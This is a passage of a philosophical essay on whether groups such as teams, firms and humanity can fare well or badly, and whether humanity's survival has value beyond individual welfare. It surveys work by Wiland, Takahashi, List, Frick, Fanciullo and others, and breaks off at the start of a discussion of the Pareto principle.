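People who say that a nation itself is faring badly must also explain what its ends are, and why these aren't just the ends that its citizens or rulers have for it. Survival is a poor candidate, because a nation of miserable people can last for centuries, as Palmer's species can. Ends are easier to identify for some human groups than for a forest. The members of a trade union vote on its aims and appoint people to pursue them, so we can tell what it is for without studying its evolutionary history.

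A language has no such procedure. Parents who revive one may want it to survive, but that aim is theirs, not the language's. Most speakers just want to be understood, and their language survives as a by-product of their conversations.

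## Whether a group can be well or badly off

When a trade union wins a strike, people say that the win was good for the union. They may mean only that it was good for the workers, or they may mean that the union itself is better off, in the way a person can be. If a union can literally be better off, individuals aren't the only things that can benefit. The argument that whatever is good is good for some individual assumes that they are, so it would have a false premise.

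Philosophers who defend group welfare mostly have group agents in mind, organised groups that form and act on aims and beliefs through their own procedures. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives corporations, courts and even entire states as examples. For List, an agent is any system that can act on internal states that work as beliefs and desires. This standard isn't very high, since robots can meet it too. The shoppers in a supermarket aren't a group agent. Two people carrying a piano downstairs aren't one either, because each person's intentions explain what they do. A firm often does qualify, and economists can make good sense of its behaviour by treating it as a single rational agent.

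### Four positions

Wiland (2022), in *What Is Group Well-Being?*, sets out four views of how a group's welfare is related to the welfare of its members:

1. Groups have no welfare, and talking as if they did is just a handy way to talk about many people at once.
2. A group's welfare is a mathematical function of its members' welfare and depends on nothing else.
3. A group's welfare depends partly on its members' welfare and partly on other things, such as whether the group achieves its mission.
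4. A group's welfare consists entirely of other things.

He calls these eliminativism, the reductive view, partialism and the independent view, and he suspects that different ones are right for different groups. He finds eliminativism plausible for a crowd waiting for a Walmart to open, and thinks the independent view might suit a profit-making company. Suppose a factory does better the more widgets it makes. An epidemic would then be bad for both the workers and the factory. It would be bad for the factory only because sick people make fewer widgets, so the workers' suffering would cause the factory's loss but not be part of it.

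Economists tend to take the reductive view for granted and look for the right function of members' well-being. When Rice applied totals and averages to chimpanzees, he found that a total favours large groups and that a few lucky members can pull up an average. Both methods have the same drawbacks here. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whose book *Well-Being* (2015) Wiland discusses, describes a case that is awkward for both. One group has 100 moderately well-off people, and the other has 99 unhappy people and George, who is extraordinarily well off.

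With invented numbers, everyone in the first group might have a welfare of 50, for a total of 5,000 and an average of 50. In the second group, 99 people are at −10 and George is at 7,000, so the total is 6,010 and the average is 60.1. Both measures rank George's group higher, although everyone in it except George is miserable. Bradley still concludes that the average is the most plausible measure available. Wiland thinks we should look at more options first.

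The case counts against two functions, and a defender of the reductive view could choose another, such as one that gives extra weight to the worst off. But every version of the view implies that if the same people belong to a group in two outcomes and each fares equally well in both, the group does too. So a holist who wants group welfare to make a difference in an equal-welfare comparison needs partialism or the independent view.

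A football team may be worse off even when all its members are better off. Chonabayashi (2014), in *Is the wellbeing of individuals only what matters?*, imagines a school team whose best forward, Rob, is thinking of leaving to spend more time studying. He scores a lot of goals but plays selfishly, and all his teammates would secretly be happier without him. If he leaves, every member is better off, but the team may lose its winter games. Chonabayashi concludes that a group's welfare is only sometimes the sum of its members' welfare. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, gives the similar example of a company that raises wages and dividends for no good reason. The employees and shareholders gain, but it seems natural to call the decision bad for the company.

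It does seem natural to say that losing Rob is bad for the team, but people also say that things are bad for tan lines, which have no welfare. Losing Rob is certainly bad for the team's chances of winning, and someone who doubts group welfare can say that this is all we mean.

### When your team wins

Wiland also suggests, more unusually, that you may be better off partly because a group you belong to is better off. He calls this top-down dependence and warns that it is harder to establish than it looks.

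For top-down dependence, a group's faring well has to be part of what makes a member's life go better, and not just through her feelings, desires or achievements. Suppose Pat loves her university department, and both the department and her life improve when a toxic administrator leaves. If her life improves only because she got something she wanted, this isn't top-down dependence. If she badly wanted scientists to call Pluto a planet, their decision could affect her welfare in the same way. It also isn't enough that some of the good things in her life involve groups. Stealing a base requires belonging to a baseball team, but playing baseball might be good for Pat however her team is doing.

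Wiland's best case is a cross-country race in which each college enters seven runners but only the five fastest count towards the score. Arkansas beats Brigham Young University. The sixth runner on each team doesn't affect the result, and the two finish in the same time, so their individual achievements are identical. The Brigham Young runner grew up in Arkansas, has always supported its teams and is as pleased by the result as the Arkansas runner. Wiland still finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner benefits in a way that the other doesn't, because her own team has done well.

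Many people will agree with Wiland about the runners, but an individualist can explain the difference by saying that it is good for a person to have been on a winning team. Being on a winning team is a fact about a group, just as stealing a base is, and it doesn't imply that the team has a welfare. Wiland's own point about baseball therefore weakens his example.

He has a better reply to the objection that a department's success can't help members who don't care about it. Owning an excellent espresso machine is good for you only if nobody is torturing you, but the absence of torture isn't what makes the machine good. Similarly, caring about the department might be a condition for benefiting from its success without being the source of the benefit.

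If top-down dependence exists, we have a new reason to choose our groups carefully. But it supports holism less than holists might hope, because any benefit Pat gets from her department is part of her own welfare, which value individualists already count.

### Which theories of welfare let groups in

Takahashi argues that most theories of welfare, if true, apply to groups as well as to people. If a person fares well when her desires are satisfied, a group that has desires should too. It is hard to deny that charities have aims and projects, such as reducing poverty by investing in farming. Many philosophers think that a state counts as a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system consists of. On that account, a committee's decision could give a charity a desire that no member has privately. This would explain why a company's welfare can fall while everyone in it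 gains.

Objective lists of goods often include achievement, which a charity can have by reducing poverty. Some groups may also have knowledge or exercise virtue. Some hedonists would also have to accept that groups can be well or badly off, because they understand pleasure as an attitude, being pleased that something is so, rather than a feeling. In *The Good Life & Group Agents*, Patterson (2025) proposes a theory specifically for group agents, in which what is good for them depends on their capacity to realise, through their own autonomous actions, a narrative about who they are.

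That leaves ordinary hedonism, and any other theory on which nothing can benefit a subject unless the subject feels something. Lovett and Riedener, in *Group agents and moral status*, favour a theory of this kind. They suggest that friendships, knowledge and projects improve a person's life only if the person endorses them, and that endorsing something means feeling positively about it. A firm can pass a resolution in favour of its projects, but it presumably can't feel positively about them.

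### The consciousness objection

Lovett and Riedener use this to argue against group welfare:

1. Only beings with the capacity for phenomenal consciousness have welfare.
2. Organisations don't have that capacity.
3. So organisations don't have welfare.

A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. Takahashi accepts the second premise for the sake of argument and argues against the first, which he calls the consciousness requirement. Many philosophers of welfare accept this requirement, and he thinks they have two main reasons.

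One argument that only conscious beings can be well or badly off is that this seems to follow from good theories of welfare. Takahashi answers that it follows only from theories on which nothing matters to welfare except experience, and most philosophers reject those, often because of cases like Nozick's experience machine. The more popular theories support the opposite conclusion, since groups can have desires and achievements.

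Takahashi adds that groups could have welfare even if hedonism is true. He imagines Daisy, who was happy until a car accident left her awake and able to talk but unable to feel pleasure or pain or to want anything. According to hedonism, nothing can now make her life go well or badly. Yet it makes sense to say that she is worse off than before the accident, and Takahashi thinks we can compare the two times only if she has some level of welfare now. That level must be zero, the same as for a man whose pleasures and pains always exactly cancel out. So a subject might have a level of welfare that can only be zero, and a firm might be such a subject. Takahashi thinks this could matter morally. For example, we might owe it to the firm not to break a contract, or the gap between its welfare and ours might be a bad kind of inequality.

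But Daisy is conscious, so she meets the requirement. Her case shows a gap in the hedonist's argument for that requirement, but it gives no reason to think that a firm has a welfare of zero, as Daisy does, rather than no welfare at all, like a chair.

The other reason for the requirement is that it explains why apples and chairs have no welfare. Takahashi replies that a weaker requirement explains this just as well: something has welfare only if it has the capacity for consciousness *or has a part that has welfare*. A chair meets neither condition, but a club meets the second because its members have welfare. He suggests that the two conditions belong together because anything that meets either one contains the capacity for consciousness, much as an apple is red because its skin is red.

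### A man who is conscious for fifteen years

Takahashi also offers a counterexample to the original requirement. Ian is injured at five and loses the capacity for consciousness. He regains it thirty years later and has five healthy years. Another accident then leaves him in a vegetative state for thirty years, after which he recovers, lives well for five more years and dies at seventy-five. We can call Ian's life unfortunate, so his life as a whole has some level of welfare. But he lacked the capacity for consciousness for sixty of his seventy-five years, and Takahashi finds it hard to say that Ian, considered over his whole life, has that capacity.

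The obvious reply is to apply the requirement to each moment, so that someone has welfare at a given moment only if he has the capacity for consciousness then. Ian's life would then have a level of welfare because he could fare well or badly during fifteen years of it. Takahashi says that defenders of this reply must explain why a capacity Ian has only at some times is enough to give his whole life a level of welfare. That doesn't seem so difficult, since a man who can walk during only fifteen of his seventy-five years may still have walked a long way in his life. The relevant difference is that Ian himself was conscious for those years, whereas the club never is, on the assumption Takahashi has accepted.

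His answer relies on perdurantism, the view that people have parts in time as well as in space, so that Ian's first five years are a part of him in much the same sense as his arm. Suppose Ian had an identical twin, Ivan, who died in the first accident. Ivan had a welfare during his short life. The part of Ian that spans those same five years was intrinsically just like Ivan, so it must have had a welfare too, whatever happened to Ian afterwards. On this view, the whole Ian is conscious only in the sense that some of his parts are. If parts in time can make the whole man eligible for welfare, Takahashi sees no reason why parts in space, such as the members of a club, can't make the whole club eligible.

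Time and space are not always alike in this way. A house can't be robust unless it is robust at some time, but one robust room doesn't make a robust house. Takahashi replies that he is only loosening a necessary condition, which can't make a true condition false. He is right, but because the condition is only necessary, it can't show that any group has welfare. A forest with deer in it also meets the loosened condition, and he doesn't claim that forests fare well or badly.

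The positive case for group welfare therefore rests on Takahashi's argument from theories of welfare, but robots pose a problem for that argument. A parcel-sorting machine can have desires in List's sense. If satisfying such desires is enough for welfare, the machine is better off whenever a parcel goes down the right chute. Under Takahashi's weaker requirement, it isn't better off, because it isn't conscious and has no parts that fare well. He could give up that requirement, which he says his argument doesn't need, and accept that machines have welfare. Or he could say that desires count only in subjects that meet the requirement. But then his opponents could likewise say that desires count only in conscious subjects, and a charity's desires would no longer show that it has welfare.

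### Could the United States be conscious?

A few philosophers would reject the second premise instead. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel 2014) starts from the view that you are conscious because the matter in you is organised in the right way. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent squid-like aliens who write poetry and philosophise about their own experience, and whose brains are spread across a thousand detachable limbs that communicate by light signals. He also imagines sociable woolly creatures whose heads contain ten million tiny insects in place of neurons. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be prejudice to deny that these aliens are conscious just because there are gaps between their parts. If so, gaps between people can't rule out consciousness in a country either. The United States takes in information, regulates itself and responds to its surroundings.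 It doesn't have to be very clever to be conscious, since most of us think that rabbits are conscious.

Schwitzgebel finds no good argument for the rule that a conscious being can't have other conscious beings as parts. The rule also has odd results. It implies that if tiny conscious creatures moved into your brain and each did the work of one neuron, you would stop being conscious, even though you would behave and talk exactly as before.

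List disagrees about the United States, though he calls his argument tentative. He accepts that a group can be aware of things in a practical sense. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence, meaning that it holds the information and can report and use it, but this doesn't settle whether there is anything it feels like to be the FBI. List relies on integrated information theory, according to which consciousness arises where a system integrates information, and he argues that groups don't integrate it enough. The theory is controversial. Kramer (2021), in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, replies that groups could in principle integrate enough information, though their experience would probably be very different from their members'.

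Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, looks for a principle that would rule out consciousness in countries without ruling it out in the aliens. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that Kammerer's principle seems ad hoc and may not even rule out consciousness in existing groups. The principle also makes a group's consciousness depend on details of its members' inner workings, which seems strange.

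Intuition is an unreliable guide to whether groups have feelings. List mentions an experiment in which people were much less willing to ascribe feelings than intentions to groups, but he also mentions another that suggests this reluctance varies between cultures. Even if Schwitzgebel is right, we would know almost nothing about the welfare of the United States. A recession that makes millions of Americans miserable might be painful or pleasant for the country, or the country might not notice it.

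### Promises to a university

People who deny that groups have welfare still have to explain why we seem to owe things to organisations. Lovett and Riedener notice that we seem to owe them some things but not others. Nobody thinks that Goldman Sachs has a moral right to vote, or that breaking up Standard Oil was like killing someone. But if you promise the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then go on holiday instead, you seem to wrong the university. And if an orphanage gave you a happy childhood, you seem to owe it some help when it runs short of money.

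The debts can't simply be owed to the people who worked there. By the time the orphanage asks for help, all the staff who looked after you may have left, and sending them flowers wouldn't settle what you owe. Lovett and Riedener argue that people have an interest in doing things well together as part of an organised group. If you break your promise to Oxford, you make it harder for the university to act successfully, which harms its current members. You therefore owe the obligation to them, but you fulfil it by helping the university. Goldman's employees may also want a vote for their bank, but everyone else has a stronger interest in their not getting extra influence.

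This works well for a university full of willing scholars but less well for a hospital staffed by resentful conscripts, because Lovett and Riedener think taking part in a group's actions is good for people only if they do it willingly. Breaking a promise to that hospital might harm its patients, but it wouldn't harm the staff in the way the theory describes. Lovett and Riedener accept something like this for autocratic states, whose subjects they think are less likely to have political obligations than citizens of democracies.

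Their view isn't purely individualist either. Although they deny that organisations have welfare, they seem to believe in impersonal value. They think it is good for people to take part in a complex organisation because such organisations are impressive and valuable in themselves, as the Grand Canyon and the Mona Lisa are. They say this value need not be good for anyone.

Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, agrees that only sentient beings have rights for their own sake, but thinks that organisations can borrow sentience from their members. Suppose a university drops in the international rankings. A lecturer who doesn't personally care about rankings may still feel humiliated at work, because her role and the university's culture require her to see things from its point of view. Collins argues that this humiliation belongs to the university because, although the lecturer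 feels it, the concern about rankings that makes it humiliation comes from the institution. The university might then have a right not to be gratuitously humiliated.

Saying that the lecturer and the university each feel humiliated would count one feeling twice. Collins accepts that there is only one feeling, but says that the complete emotion belongs to the university, as does any right based on it. This is hard to accept from the lecturer's side, because she is the one who might lose sleep, even if she wouldn't have cared about the rankings in another job. Collins wants to give groups only a few rights. She doubts that these include a right to vote, and she expects individuals' rights to outweigh groups' rights in most conflicts.

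### Fifty or fifty-five

Double counting is a more general problem for anyone who includes the welfare of groups in a total. Suppose a chess club has ten members, each with a welfare of 5, and the club itself has a welfare of 5. It is unclear whether the total is 55, or 50 because the members' welfare already includes the club's.

If the club's welfare is just the average of its members' welfare, adding the extra 5 to the 50 counts the same welfare twice. When one member's welfare rises by 1, the club's average rises by 0.1, so the total rises by 1.1. A hermit whose welfare rises by 1 adds only 1, so people who join clubs would count for more than people who don't. And if the same ten members registered a second club, the total would rise from 55 to 60 even though no member's welfare had changed. Takahashi says that a group would be a further subject with its own distinct welfare even if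 that welfare came entirely from its members' welfare. That may be true, but it isn't a good reason to add the members' welfare again.

On the independent view, 55 might be correct. If the club fares well by winning tournaments, its 5 isn't already counted in the members' welfare. On partialism, the total might lie between 50 and 55. If half of the club's welfare comes from its members' welfare and half from its results, only 2.5 of the 5 is new, and the total is 52.5. But we would need a common scale before adding anything, and it is hard to see what would make a chess club exactly as well off as one of its members. A multinational company has thousands of aims, so a desire theorist may have to say that when many of them are satisfied, the company is better off than anyone alive.

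Top-down dependence complicates the sum further. Wiland imagines that you make an important discovery and your welfare rises. Your department then fares better because you do, you fare better because it does, and so on for ever. He uses made-up numbers to show that these gains need not add up to infinity. Suppose you start at 50 and your department at 500, with a tenth of the department's welfare depending on yours and a tenth of yours depending on the department's. The discovery takes you from 50 to 60, a rise of 20 percent. This raises the department by 2 percent, to 510, which in turn raises you by 0.2 percent, to about 60.1. Each percentage rise is a tenth of the one before, so both figures soon level off.

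Wiland thinks this loop is most likely in groups whose job is to look after their members and whose members identify with them, such as families and unions. The Wobblies, a radical union, had the motto "an injury to one is an injury to all", which he thinks may be closer to the literal truth than it sounds. But his figures show only that the loop is coherent, not that we should add your 60.1 to the department's 510. Each number already includes a share of the other, so adding them would count some of your discovery more than once.

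### Whether it would matter

A group might have a welfare that we have little or no reason to promote, as Basl concluded about corkscrews. Takahashi thinks beneficence seems to require us to consider any group that can fare well, but he is inclined to give groups only partial moral status. Chonabayashi finds it obvious that Rob should leave the team if everyone in it will be happier, which suggests that the team's welfare matters less than theirs, or perhaps not at all.

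He also asks whether you should save a family of three or three unconnected people if you can't save both. If you prefer the family, you might believe that a family has a value of its own. But the choice also affects people differently, since the three unconnected people may leave three sets of grieving relatives, and the family members would have each other afterwards. If you suppose that all these effects are equal, it is much less clear that you should prefer the family.

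We can test a club in the same way. Suppose a society of amateur naturalists sets out to record every moth species in its county. In one outcome it succeeds, and in the other it misses one rare species and nobody ever finds out. Its members and everyone else fare equally well in both. On a simple desire theory, the society is better off if it succeeds, but it is hard to care about this for the society's sake. Someone who thinks that a woman's unfelt successes are good for her should say why the society is different. The most natural answer, and the idea behind the consciousness requirement, is that the woman has a point of view from which her life matters.

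Even people who care about the society's success can't easily apply the idea to an old language. Its speakers usually have no procedure for forming aims together, and neither does humanity. A village could set up a language council, with officers and a budget, to keep the old language alive. If the language died anyway, the council would have failed, and on a desire theory it would be worse off. But villagers who happily took up the language of the next valley might have voted to close the council, and it would then have no aim left to frustrate.

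## Whether humanity and its history have value in themselves

Many people think that human extinction would be a loss over and above what individuals would lose, even though humanity has nothing like a village language council to decide what all of us are trying to do together. They may mean that humanity is a subject that can fare well or badly, as a person can, or that it is an object worth preserving for its own sake, like a great painting, which has no welfare. An argument for one claim may not support the other.

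### Humanity as an agent

The arguments for group welfare might apply to humanity if it were a group agent. List developed his account of group agency with the philosopher Philip Pettit, and Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) sets out what a group needs to be an agent. It must be organised so that it can act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must intentionally follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson, or of a voice they construct together, for example by voting. The group can then make and honour commitments.

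Pettit uses a robot that sets fallen bottles upright to illustrate the flexibility that any agent needs. The robot has to adjust to each bottle's size, shape and position. Humanity has occasionally looked a little like such an agent, as when people eradicated smallpox by finding outbreaks and responding to each one. But governments and health agencies coordinated that work, and most people alive at the time weren't following anyone's guidance as members of humanity. No one could have made a promise on humanity's behalf, either.

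Collins argues in another paper that large groups such as humanity can have abilities without being agents, but can't have obligations. For example, humanity may be able to stop burning coal, but any duty to stop would have to belong to others, such as governments or individuals.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks we should sometimes take up the perspective of humanity, including the hundred billion people who lived before us and the generations to come. In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord (2020) grants that humanity "is not a coherent agent", but replies that all collective agents have internal disagreements and that we still talk about a company's interests. A company's board, however, can settle a disagreement with a decision that binds the company. Even if the living set up a world government, the dead and the unborn could not take part in its decisions.

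Ord also compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is 200,000 years old, the equivalent of sixteen in an eighty-year life. Like many sixteen-year-olds, humanity is gaining strength faster than good judgement. *A good exit*, by Handfield, quotes James Lenman, who doubts that the history of a species has stages of this kind. Today will turn out to have been our childhood if people survive for countless millennia, or our old age if we disappear tomorrow. Teenagers mature on a fairly predictable schedule, but nothing similar guarantees that a species will become wiser.

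In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity as a whole has virtues and vices, such as patience or imprudence. He says we could treat these as fundamentally important or "simply as a useful way of diagnosing" our weaknesses. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks* (2025), Sandberg defends a view closer to the literal claim that a civilization itself can have virtues. For him, a patient civilization makes long-range plans because it understands its situation and can restrain short-term impulses. A civilization can be patient even if its members are not, since its laws can make impatient people save for the future.

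How much this claim requires depends on what a collective virtue is. One account that Sandberg discusses requires only stable good behaviour, so even a market that reliably makes people prosperous could be virtuous. Stricter accounts require the members to be committed to a good end because it is good, and most traders aren't. Few people have ever jointly committed to humanity's long-term survival, so on the stricter accounts humanity probably doesn't have that virtue yet.

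Even if humanity literally had virtues, that wouldn't show that it can fare well or badly. Sandberg concludes that a collective could have virtues without being a moral patient, meaning something whose treatment matters for its own sake. Ord's practical advice also works on the modest reading. Someone who calls a country too impatient to maintain its sea walls is usually worried about the people who live behind them. If humanity did become a group agent, its welfare would still be open to the same doubts as a company's, including the objection that welfare requires consciousness.

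### Frick's argument

Someone who values humanity as an object can set these doubts aside. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two answers to the question of why we should ensure that humanity survives. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. But a trillion people could either live all at once and then die out, or live in smaller generations over a very long time, with equally good lives. If only the number of happy lives matters, neither history is better. Most of us want humanity to go on, but don't want it to be as numerous as possible at any one time.

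Frick prefers an answer that starts from humanity's final value:

1. Humanity is valuable for its own sake because of its unique capacities, such as language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history.
2. The appropriate response to something with this kind of value includes caring that it continues to exist.
3. So we have a reason to ensure that humanity survives, whether or not we have any reason to create happy people.

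Just as Dworkin could cherish Tintoretto's paintings without wanting more of them, we can cherish humanity without wanting the largest possible population. Finneron-Burns objects in *'Humanity'* that humans die. We can preserve the Great Sphinx without building another one, but a forest survives only if new trees replace the old. If we cherish individual humans, we could respect the value of those who exist and still let humanity die out, whereas cherishing humanity itself requires us to create new people. Frick can accept that requirement, because it doesn't commit him to the largest possible population. A forester has to replace enough trees to keep the forest going, but doesn't have to plant as many as the land will hold.

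The argument appeals especially to people who think that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, because they need some other reason to regret extinction. But Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, draws on John Broome to point out that their own view creates a problem for the argument. Suppose we could create a woman with a welfare of 40 or of 80. On this view, neither choice is better or worse than not creating her, yet 80 is clearly better than 40. So adding her must be neutral in a looser sense than adding zero to a sum, because it stays neutral even when her welfare is 40 higher. Adding billions of people may likewise stay neutral even when we count humanity's final value, and then survival wouldn't be better than extinction overall.

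Handfield tests whether it is better for a species to last longer by imagining two histories of humanity, one with a population the size of New York's that soon dies out and the other with a population the size of Swindon's, an English town, that lasts far longer. In round figures, the first might have eight million people for 1,000 years and the second 200,000 people for 40,000 years. Each person in one history has a counterpart in the other whose life is equally good. Frick's argument seems to favour the longer history, but Handfield sees no reason to prefer either.

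He does think a longer life may be better for a person even if it contains no more good things. Haydn's long life may have been better in this way than Mozart's short one. But like Lenman, he doubts that the history of a species has a shape that would make an early end tragic. He also doesn't think progress is valuable merely because it continues. It would be strange to wish that chemists had discovered fewer elements so that they could spread the discoveries over more centuries.

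### Keeping what already exists

Frick's second step resembles an argument by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and cast a slightly better one from the metal. Cohen thinks a curator who happily did so would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty.

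Frick distinguishes valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its relation to you. A man who won't part with a chipped mug he has had for thirty years values it in the second way. Many of us may value humanity in that way too, because it is ours. But this would give a visiting alien no reason to save us, so Frick needs the first kind of valuing, which doesn't depend on a personal connection.

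Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, agrees that we shouldn't treat the statue as a mere container, but doubts that this is enough to support Cohen's bias. You could trade a dress that belonged to Princess Diana for another of hers that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree, without treating either dress as a tool. We also don't try to preserve every chalk drawing on a pavement, and we gladly swap a pleasant sensation for a more pleasant one.

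Nebel proposes instead that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because preserving it is good for it. He is willing to apply this to sculptures and ecosystems as well as people. But to use his principle to argue for preserving humanity, we would have to believe that survival is good for humanity itself, a claim that holists who compare humanity to a painting hoped to avoid.

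Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves this kind of protection. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, so he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they had some good features. Humanity may not meet that standard, since humans have run extermination camps as well as written string quartets. Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy, because the species "has lost its worthy status". He seems to be holding humanity guilty, which is hard to accept if humanity isn't an agent, especially since the victims were human too.

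Mogensen can doubt whether humanity is valuable on the whole without blaming it for anything. He adds that anyone who wants to conserve species has a further reason for doubt. Over the last 500 years, human activity has driven mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at least as fast as they disappeared in the great mass extinctions. People could stop causing extinctions without dying out, so this isn't an argument for our own extinction. But someone who shares Cohen's bias can't apply it to humanity and ignore it when humanity destroys other valuable things.

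### Princess Diana's dress

In 1983, Christine Korsgaard defended the possibility that a thing could have final value, or value for its own sake, partly because of its relations to other things. An old language could have value in this way. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen used the example of a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. A tailor could make an equally elegant copy, thread by thread, but if people value the original for its own sake because it was Diana's, the copy may still be worth less.

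A thing's origin can even count against keeping it. Nebel imagines that scholars find what seems to be the second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, then learn that the medieval philosopher Averroes wrote it. The forgery might be valuable in itself. But Nebel thinks we should exchange it for Aristotle's lost original if we could, although Cohen's principle gives us a reason to keep the existing book.

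Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that historical significance explains many of Cohen's cases without appealing to a bias towards what exists. If an old statue's history adds to its value, a slightly more beautiful replacement may not be better overall. Sass also recognises that we may seem to have stronger reason to preserve historic things than to create new ones, so part of Cohen's view may still hold.

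It is harder to say whether a whole civilization can have this kind of value. Suppose that an exact copy of this morning's Earth appears by chance on the other side of the galaxy. Its people seem to remember going to school, and its libraries are full of books that nobody wrote. On a list theory, the copies may be worse off than we are because they haven't achieved what they remember achieving. So to test whether history itself has value, we have to give them something that makes up for this, and then ask whether our civilization is still worth more than theirs.

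Many people will feel that it is, because someone really built our cathedrals. But the comparison with the dress is imperfect. The dress gets its special value from Diana, who is separate from it and already matters. The people who built the cathedrals are part of our civilization's history, so we still need to know what makes that history valuable. An individualist can say that this history matters because of what those people achieved in their own lives and did for others.

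Individualists can also explain why we care about where later achievements come from. Handfield thinks our lives may go better if future generations carry on our projects. If unrelated aliens happened to produce the same works in a remote part of the universe, he says, those works would add nothing to our welfare. On this view, the connection between generations matters because it benefits the people whose projects are continued.

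History alone gives us a weaker reason to prevent extinction than we might expect, because extinction wouldn't change the past. If humanity ended tomorrow, the dress would still have been Diana's and people would still have built the cathedrals. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard link the past more closely to the future. They think letting humanity end would wrong people who made great sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices are worthwhile only if later people exist and have good lives. But this would be a reason to keep humanity going partly for the sake of individuals who have died, so an individualist could accept it.

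### Changing one life at a time

If humanity's survival has extra value, how much does it have? Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that no one can answer this in a principled way. In his version of extinction nobody dies early. People simply stop having children, and the last of them dies around 2200. He compares this with futures in which humanity continues:

1. If every future life were just barely not worth living, extinction would be better.
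2. If every future life were just barely worth living, survival would be better.
3. We can turn the better of these futures into the worse one by changing one life at a time from slightly good to slightly bad.
4. So at some point survival stops being better than extinction, and anyone who believes in the extra value should be able to explain where.

Suppose there will be 1,000 more people, and each life is worth either 1 or −1. If only welfare counts, survival is better than extinction until the total falls to zero, with 500 lives of each kind. If survival has an extra value of 300, it remains better until the total falls to −300, with 350 good lives and 650 bad ones. But nothing seems to justify 300 rather than 100 or 600.

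Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state, so he could say that its survival has extra value only when the total value of future lives isn't negative. Fanciullo replies that the extra value would then make a difference only when that total is exactly zero. That is true if survival or extinction is all that's at stake. But if future lives are worth 10 in total and humanity's survival adds 300, together they could justify a loss of 200 to people alive today, which the future lives alone couldn't.

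The problem with this reply is that the future's value drops suddenly. When the total is zero, the future is worth 300, but if one slightly good life becomes slightly bad, the future is worth −2. It is hard to believe that so much value could depend on one life. Frick could let the extra value fade gradually as people's lives get worse, but he would have to say how quickly.

Another reply is that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Parfit thought that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, but that they weren't exactly equal either, since one more brilliant paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Survival and extinction might be similarly hard to rank across a range of cases. Fanciullo answers that this range has to end before we reach the future in which every life is bad, and that we would have no better reason to end it at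 one point than at another.

Fanciullo admits that the line could exist even if we can't find it, and that he hasn't refuted the views he criticises. People who count only welfare also have to explain their weights, such as how much toothache would cancel out the good of a long friendship, or how much misery would make a life not worth living. Fanciullo assumes answers to these questions in his examples. Still, most of us have some experience of weighing pains against pleasures, whereas nobody has experience of weighing them against the existence of humanity.

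### What the word refers to

Holists might say that in the worst of Fanciullo's futures humanity has already ended, even though people are still alive. Finneron-Burns shows that this depends on what "humanity" means. The word could refer to the species, or to human abilities, achievements and flourishing. Some writers also treat humanity as a corporate entity that continues as its members come and go. Frick imagines generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before them. He says the species would survive, but much of what we mean by humanity would be lost.

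Finneron-Burns tests the definitions with four cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can barely survive and can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human life is wretched. In the last, computers that run copies of human minds replace all biological humans and carry on their science, art and friendships. She favours a definition that requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing.

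| Does humanity survive? | As a species | As capacities and flourishing | On Finneron-Burns's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people left | Yes, for now | No | No |
| Nobody can reason | Yes | No | No |
| Every life is wretched | Yes | No | No |
| Copied minds replace humans | No | Yes | No |

Each definition causes trouble for the view that humanity has final value. If the value lies in the species, the virus destroys none of it. If it lies in the capacities, other beings who had them might do just as well, although Cohen warned against treating a valuable thing as a replaceable container. Finneron-Burns avoids both results by including human bodies in the definition, but then has to explain why bodies matter. Drawing on Bernard Williams, she suggests that they may not matter from the point of view of the universe but matter to us because we feel kinship with other humans. Humanity's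 value would then depend on our relationship to it, which makes it more like the chipped mug than the statue.

Including flourishing in the definition of humanity doesn't help much against Fanciullo either. As we change good lives to bad ones, we now have to say when humanity stops existing, instead of when its value stops being large enough. That boundary may be vague, like the number of trees that make a forest, but its vagueness wouldn't settle how much humanity is worth.

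Finneron-Burns adds that the good of humanity, on her definition, can conflict with the good of individual humans. For example, people might have to give up meat, travel and washing machines to reduce the risk that climate change ends humanity. An individualist could ask them to do so for the sake of others, including future people. Someone who thinks humanity's survival has value in itself might have to ask for the same sacrifice even if it left everyone worse off.

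## What it costs to count goods that benefit no one

Anyone who gives weight to something besides people's welfare will find it hard to avoid demands like asking everyone to accept a worse life for the sake of humanity's survival. *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2001) proves that if you judge policies partly by something other than welfare, you will sometimes have to prefer a policy that is worse for everyone. The paper is about principles of fairness, such as the common view that a punishment should fit the crime even if nobody is better off as a result. The same proof applies to a holist who thinks that an old language has final value.

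### From a tie to a loss for everyone

The proof starts from three assumptions:

1. Two outcomes are equally good for each person, but one of them is better than the other.
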